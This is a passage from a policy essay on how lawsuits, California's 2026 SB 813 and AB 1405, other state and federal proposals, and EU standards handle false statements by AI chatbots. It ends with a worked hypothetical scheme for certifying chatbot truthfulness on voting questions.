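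Public figures in the United States must meet a stricter test called actual malice, which requires proof that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A first hallucination would rarely qualify, because nobody at the company has seen it, but one that follows a complaint might. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements in his lawsuit came later. The judge said the letters could help prove malice if they identified the falsehoods and reached the people responsible.

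A rule that depends on complaints gives companies a good reason to correct known errors but much less reason to prevent new ones. It also doesn't help people who don't know what a chatbot has told others about them. The Aachen doctor found out from a colleague, and Wolf River from customers who had already cancelled. An applicant rejected for a job because an AI system attributed someone else's conviction to her may never learn why.

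### Falsehoods that nobody sues over

Many false AI statements do too little harm to any one person to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a chatbot gives 200,000 people the wrong deadline for a payment, and each of them pays a $20 late fee. Together they lose $4 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. Moffatt could pursue a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has a cheap online tribunal for small claims. A class action could combine the claims, but they may be hard to prove together because the chatbot may have worded each answer differently and some users will have checked the date elsewhere.

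Defamation law also doesn't cover falsehoods that concern nobody in particular, such as Muse Spark's wrong election date, which damaged no one's reputation. A voter who relied on that date could try a claim like Moffatt's, but she would have trouble showing a financial loss.

A business that loses money because of a false AI statement can sometimes sue. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes a dispute over an AI tool that produced fake recommendations for social media. The court found that two companies had failed to take reasonable care in how the tool worked and what it was for, and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan. Like the competitors who report false advertisements, a business may have the money and motive to bring a case that no individual reader would. But fake recommendations are deliberate, and a rival might find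 it harder to show that an unintentional error about history or medicine had cost it money.

### Have lawsuits changed any products?

The clearest change came in the Munich case. After the publisher complained, Google's overview began to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the court no longer needed to act because machine learning had revised the text. The court disagreed because the overviews vary and the old accusations could return. The correction came before the ruling, and the complaint may well have prompted it, but ordinary variation could also explain it. The correction helped only one publisher, and there is no evidence that Google's AI became less likely to confuse other businesses.

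Soon after the Air Canada ruling, the news site Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's website. Removing a chatbot prevents its false answers, but users also lose its accurate ones. Meta's settlement with Starbuck gave him an advisory role, but it doesn't seem to have led to any published measurements of errors.

Google's response to Starbuck's lawsuit is a reason to be cautious about companies' accounts of their own fixes. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023". But the 22 statements in the lawsuit date from August to October 2025. If Starbuck recorded them correctly, Google's changes in 2023 did not fully solve the problem.

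Court rulings could improve products more broadly by rewarding precautions. OpenAI and the Hangzhou company both won partly because they had tried to reduce hallucinations, so other developers have a reason to do the same and document it. To test this, researchers could ask chatbots about several hundred randomly chosen businesses before and after a major ruling, and compare the results with those for businesses in a country where the law had not changed.

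### Why the published cases are a poor sample

PPC Land counted Wolf River's case among at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years. The election audits alone found far more than six errors, so the people who sue are unusual. They tend to have a reputation to protect, money for lawyers and an accusation serious enough to justify a suit. Starbuck also had a large following and a political dispute with the companies.

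Settlements also distort the sample. A company has the most reason to settle when it expects to lose, and a settled case produces no judgment. Starbuck's claim against Meta was settled, while Walters, who admitted that he had suffered no harm, pursued his case to judgment and lost. If this pattern is common, published final judgments understate AI companies' risk of liability.

Early rulings can give the opposite impression. The Delaware judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and the German courts decided in fast proceedings before any full trial. A count of wins and losses would mix these rulings with final judgments. It would also be a poor measure of how truthful AI systems are on average, since a chatbot could stop defaming people and still give voters the wrong election date.

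## Private verifiers supervised by the state

Lawsuits begin after a false statement has hurt somebody, and most false AI statements never lead to one. The main hybrid design would have private experts look for errors earlier, under state supervision. As in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, the government sets the required outcome and approves private bodies, here called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to test for it. A company hires an IVO to examine its system. If the system passes, the company gets a mark to show customers or some protection in court.

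Hadfield and Clark would require AI companies to hire a verifier. The California bills left the choice to companies, so the incentives for taking part matter a lot. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them: SB 813, under which the state approves independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. By then, SB 813 no longer set outcomes or offered companies protection in court.

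### The legal protection California first proposed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses the bill as it stood in March 2025. Under that version, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together. Under ordinary California law, she could win damages by proving that the developer was careless. The bill would have let even a careless developer defeat her claim by producing its certificate. The committee objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear the losses.

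Supervision of the certifiers would also have been weak. The bill required the attorney general to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry but set no threshold, and each applicant would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify and named itself as one of them, so it could have certified companies under rules it had promoted. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier if a system it had certified caused significant harm. This would have given certifiers a reason to be careful but would not have compensated the patient.

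A later amendment replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. The patient could have won by proving carelessness, which she normally has to do anyway, so a certificate would have helped the developer much less. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025. When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the legal protection.

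Neither version would have helped companies in most of the lawsuits over false AI statements so far. Wolf River lost contracts and Moffatt lost a discount, which are not personal injuries or property damage.

### What the 2026 laws require

Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency approves IVOs and must publish its criteria for doing so by January 1, 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. Approved IVOs report every year on their methods and any relevant funding changes, but they may redact trade secrets.

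CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers a wider group of auditors. The main provisions of the two laws compare as follows:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval or registration | Auditors that want the state's designation as an IVO | Anyone who sells audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Deadline | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029, with unregistered auditors barred from these audits from that date |
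| Payment by the audited company | Allowed at market rates, but never dependent on the result | Reasonable pay does not count as a conflict by itself |
| Independence | No operational or management dependence on the client | No audits of one's own work, no job talks with the client during an audit, and a 12-month wait for staff who held a relevant job there |
| Loss of status | The agency must write procedures that consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and other failures | Any violation can lead to removal, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |

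AB 1405 also lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and it protects employees who do so. Licensed accountants can meet several of its requirements by following their own profession's rules.

Clients can still choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform, so an auditor who fails a large client can lose next year's work. Legislators also relaxed some independence rules before the bills passed. Until August 26, SB 813 excluded any organisation that depended financially on the company it was assessing. The final text prohibits operational and management dependence and requires IVOs to manage financial conflicts, so an IVO that earned 80% of its income from OpenAI would no longer be automatically barred from assessing it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months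 after an audit. The final law bans this only during the audit.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company. Neither law requires the company to publish it, so outsiders may be unable to compare an auditor's findings with their own tests.

### Whether truthfulness is included

Neither law mentions truthfulness, hallucinations or the accuracy of what an AI system tells its users. AB 1405 does use the word "accuracy", but in a requirement that auditors explain the basis for any claims about their methods.

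SB 813 refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without defining them. The agency could therefore approve an IVO that proposes to measure how often chatbots give voters wrong dates. But it could also approve only IVOs that specialise in the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, as saying that the state would set outcomes "including safety, privacy, security, and accuracy" and that independent experts would verify them. At that stage, the bill would have created a state commission to write standards on safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness, and these might have covered factual errors. The legislature removed the commission and its standards on August 24.

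Two days later it also changed the definition of a covered audit, which only registered auditors may perform. Under the August 24 version, auditors would have checked whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. In the final version, they check the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. Like Responsible Care's certifiers, they could pass a company without measuring its results.

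### Reasons for a company to take part

Under SB 813, no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages for injuries, and an audit costs $500,000. The 2025 defence could have saved it almost the whole $20 million. Under the final law, the audit pays for itself only if it reduces expected damages by more than 2.5%. That is a small reduction, but an audit can also weaken a company's legal position. An auditor under AB 1405 must describe every deficiency it finds and keep the evidence for ten years. If the report warned about a chatbot's answers on medicines and the developer ignored the warning, an injured patient's lawyer would want the report as evidence.

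Voluntary audits therefore appeal most to companies that expect good results or intend to fix what the auditor finds. This is better than attracting bad websites, as TRUSTe did, but the least truthful systems would probably stay outside the scheme.

Customers, including the state government, could provide another incentive. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that California recently launched an AI assistant to help residents use public services and gave its agencies access to Claude. The state could require independent verification in those contracts. It wouldn't need a new law to require a truthfulness test for a chatbot it was buying, and it would have a reason to do so, because a wrong answer about a benefit deadline would cause problems for the state as well as the resident.

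### Other states and the federal draft

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires major AI developers to undergo independent audits every year, whereas California created a way to approve auditors without requiring anyone to use them. The Assembly committee describes the Illinois bill as covering developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors check whether a developer has followed its plan for catastrophic risks and met the law's other requirements, and the developer publishes a summary. Stating a wrong election date would not count as a catastrophic risk under either state's rules for advanced models.

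Virginia's law on the subject orders a study but creates no verifiers. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee in July, the trade association TechNet also pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It complained that companies could face incompatible definitions of good practice in different states.

A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to the full hybrid design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it access to unredacted documents and staff. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general. But the IVOs would mainly check how developers managed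 the risks of advanced models, so a truthfulness standard would need its own provision.

Some bills offer developers legal protection without requiring review by an independent verification organization (IVO). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal, separate from the audit law, that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports. A similar rule for false statements would reward developers for publishing their error rates, but unless it set a maximum, a developer with a very high error rate could still qualify.

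### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly argue that legislators can't write technical tests that stay useful for long. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. This is a good reason to let experts choose the test questions, but a legislature could still set a maximum error rate. Election dates, for example, are easy to check, and a 1% limit on wrong ones would still make sense after several new generations of models.

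OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, but that California could help establish the rules in the meantime. Lehane adds that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it now supported, and that it reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI risked little by supporting these two, since neither would require it to undergo an audit.

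Anthropic's proposals for outside evaluators go further than the California laws. In 2024 it wanted companies, governments and academics to experiment with third-party testing before a legal standard was chosen. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests of the most powerful models, with the government able to block a release. The company's proposed framework would let evaluators publish their criticisms, and it suggests government money or pooled funding to keep them independent of any one developer. That would address the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. Amodei's compulsory tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not factual errors.

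The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed both bills. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the BSA argues that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what the verifiers should measure. The law doesn't require an IVO to have experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, but customers and courts may treat the state's approval as a sign of quality.

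This is a strong objection where truthfulness is concerned. A company could advertise that a state-approved organisation had verified its chatbot, and few users would realise that the organisation had tested only for cybersecurity risks. SB 813 requires the agency to post a notice that it doesn't endorse any AI system, but most users will never visit the agency's website.

The BSA's related claim that the scheme is premature is less convincing. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. But if companies have no reason to hire auditors until there are rules, a state that waits for experienced auditors before writing the rules may end up with neither. The agency also has until 2028 to write its criteria, and it could approve IVOs for a few well-understood subjects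 first.

The BSA also fears that voluntary audits will become compulsory in practice, because a company without one may look careless in court. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove fault. That would be fair to small developers who can't afford an audit, but it would reduce the already slight pressure that the law puts on large developers.

### How Europe combines private standards with public law

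The EU's AI Act also leaves technical details to private bodies. The act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, for example, and the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to work out what companies should do. Committees of experts, many of them company employees, write the standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, any company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies.

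The European protection differs from the one in California's 2025 bill. A European company that follows a standard is in a better position with regulators, but anyone harmed by its system can still sue.

The BSA wants California to rely on international standards too. Standards bodies can draw on far more expertise than a small agency. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same point about SB 813's proposed commission, arguing that seven people could hardly understand AI in medicine, finance and transport. A single international test would also spare companies from proving the same thing to 50 states. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked that California accept compliance with international and federal frameworks.

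One weakness is unequal participation. A large AI company can pay staff to attend standards committees for years, while a group that represents voters or patients usually can't. Companies also agree more easily on a management procedure than on a maximum error rate that some of their products would fail. The process is slow as well, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late.

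The Commission asked for standards on how to measure and declare accuracy. These would help buyers compare two systems for screening job applications, but would do little for users of general chatbots.

In Europe, private verifiers called notified bodies check some products before sale, including many medical devices. National authorities approve these bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay them. For most other high-risk uses of AI, the developer checks its own system.

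A scandal over breast implants shows how little a notified body may see. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German organisation that had certified PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Newer rules require unannounced inspections of device makers. A certifier that reviewed a chatbot's documentation without questioning the chatbot could make the same mistake as TÜV Rheinland, and it would be much harder to excuse because questioning a chatbot costs almost nothing.

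For general-purpose models, the EU uses a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on documentation, copyright and large-scale risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. It concentrates on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a model could give thousands of voters the wrong election date while meeting all the code's commitments.

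### An example of a truthfulness certificate

No existing scheme uses certificates to limit a chatbot's falsehoods in this way, so this example is hypothetical. It borrows two features of California's laws, the approval of verifiers and the auditor registry, and adds the rest. Suppose a state sets this outcome for chatbots that answer questions about voting: they must answer at least 95% of ordinary questions, and fewer than 1% of their answers may contain a false date, place, deadline or requirement.

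The IVO builds a secret test set from questions people actually ask in English and Spanish. The questions cover many separate facts so that a chatbot relying on one outdated rule doesn't distort the result by repeating the same error. The IVO tests the public version of the chatbot at its normal settings and saves every answer.

**Threshold.** A sample will never match the true error rate exactly, so the pass mark has to be stricter than 1%. The IVO might collect 1,000 answers and allow four false ones, or collect 3,000 and allow 20. If errors are independent, the chances of passing are roughly:

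| True share of false answers | 1,000 answers, at most 4 false | 3,000 answers, at most 20 false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 92% |
| 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 2% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Both tests reliably reject bad systems. But the smaller one also rejects more than half of the systems with a 0.5% error rate, so the larger one is worth the extra work.

People grade each answer against official election records rather than news articles, which can be wrong. For example, Gizmodo's *Newsom signs AI industry approved AI regulation bills into law in California* says that SB 813 establishes a commission, but legislators removed the commission before the bill passed. A grader who trusted the article would mark a correct answer about the law as false. If a court case has left a voting rule uncertain, the IVO drops the question.

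The certificate lists the subject, the version tested, the date, the share of false answers and the share of questions refused. It covers only that subject and expires after three months, or sooner if the developer makes a major change.

**Random rechecks.** Every week after release, testers use ordinary accounts to ask the chatbot 300 new questions. Five or more false answers trigger a full test. A chatbot with a 0.5% error rate would set off a false alarm about once a year. If an update raised its error rate to 3%, the first weekly check would catch the problem about 95% of the time.

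The agency also rechecks the IVO's grading by picking one certificate in five at random and having someone else grade a sample of the saved answers. Both graders see the same text, so the IVO can't blame a discrepancy on a software update. The agency should inspect the questions as well, since an IVO could grade honestly and still help a client by asking easy ones.

A user who sees a chatbot give the wrong election date can report it to the IVO. Staff confirm the error against the official calendar, then ask the chatbot the same question in 100 different ways to see how often the error appears. If the error is frequent and an election is near, the developer must correct it within a day. Complaints about the IVO go to the agency through the kind of reporting page that AB 1405 requires.

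**Penalties.** A developer that fails a full test loses the certificate until it passes again. If it keeps displaying the mark, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could treat that as deceptive advertising. An IVO loses some of its pay for carelessness and its approval for lying.

Paying IVOs for accuracy could raise a legal question in California, because SB 813 forbids an IVO to accept payment terms that depend on the results of its assessment. A bonus for grades that match the agency's recheck seems consistent with the purpose of the rule, since it depends on whether the IVO was right, not on whether the client passed. The agency would still need to make clear that such a bonus was allowed.

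If each answer takes five minutes to check and a grader costs $60 an hour, a full test of 3,000 answers costs $15,000 and a weekly test of 300 costs $1,500. Four full tests and 52 weekly ones would cost $138,000 a year per chatbot, not counting the cost of writing questions and running the agency. This would be a negligible expense for OpenAI, but it could be too much for a developer with $1 million in revenue. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to how much their chatbots are used. With ten chatbots in the scheme, the total would be $1.38 million, and the developer of a chatbot with 0.1% of use would pay $1,380.

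The agency would assign the IVOs and pay them from the fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. California's current laws don't provide for this. To keep large developers from leaving the fund, a legislature could make the payments compulsory for every large chatbot, even if the certificate remained voluntary. Developers would then save no money by refusing the test, because they would already have paid for it.
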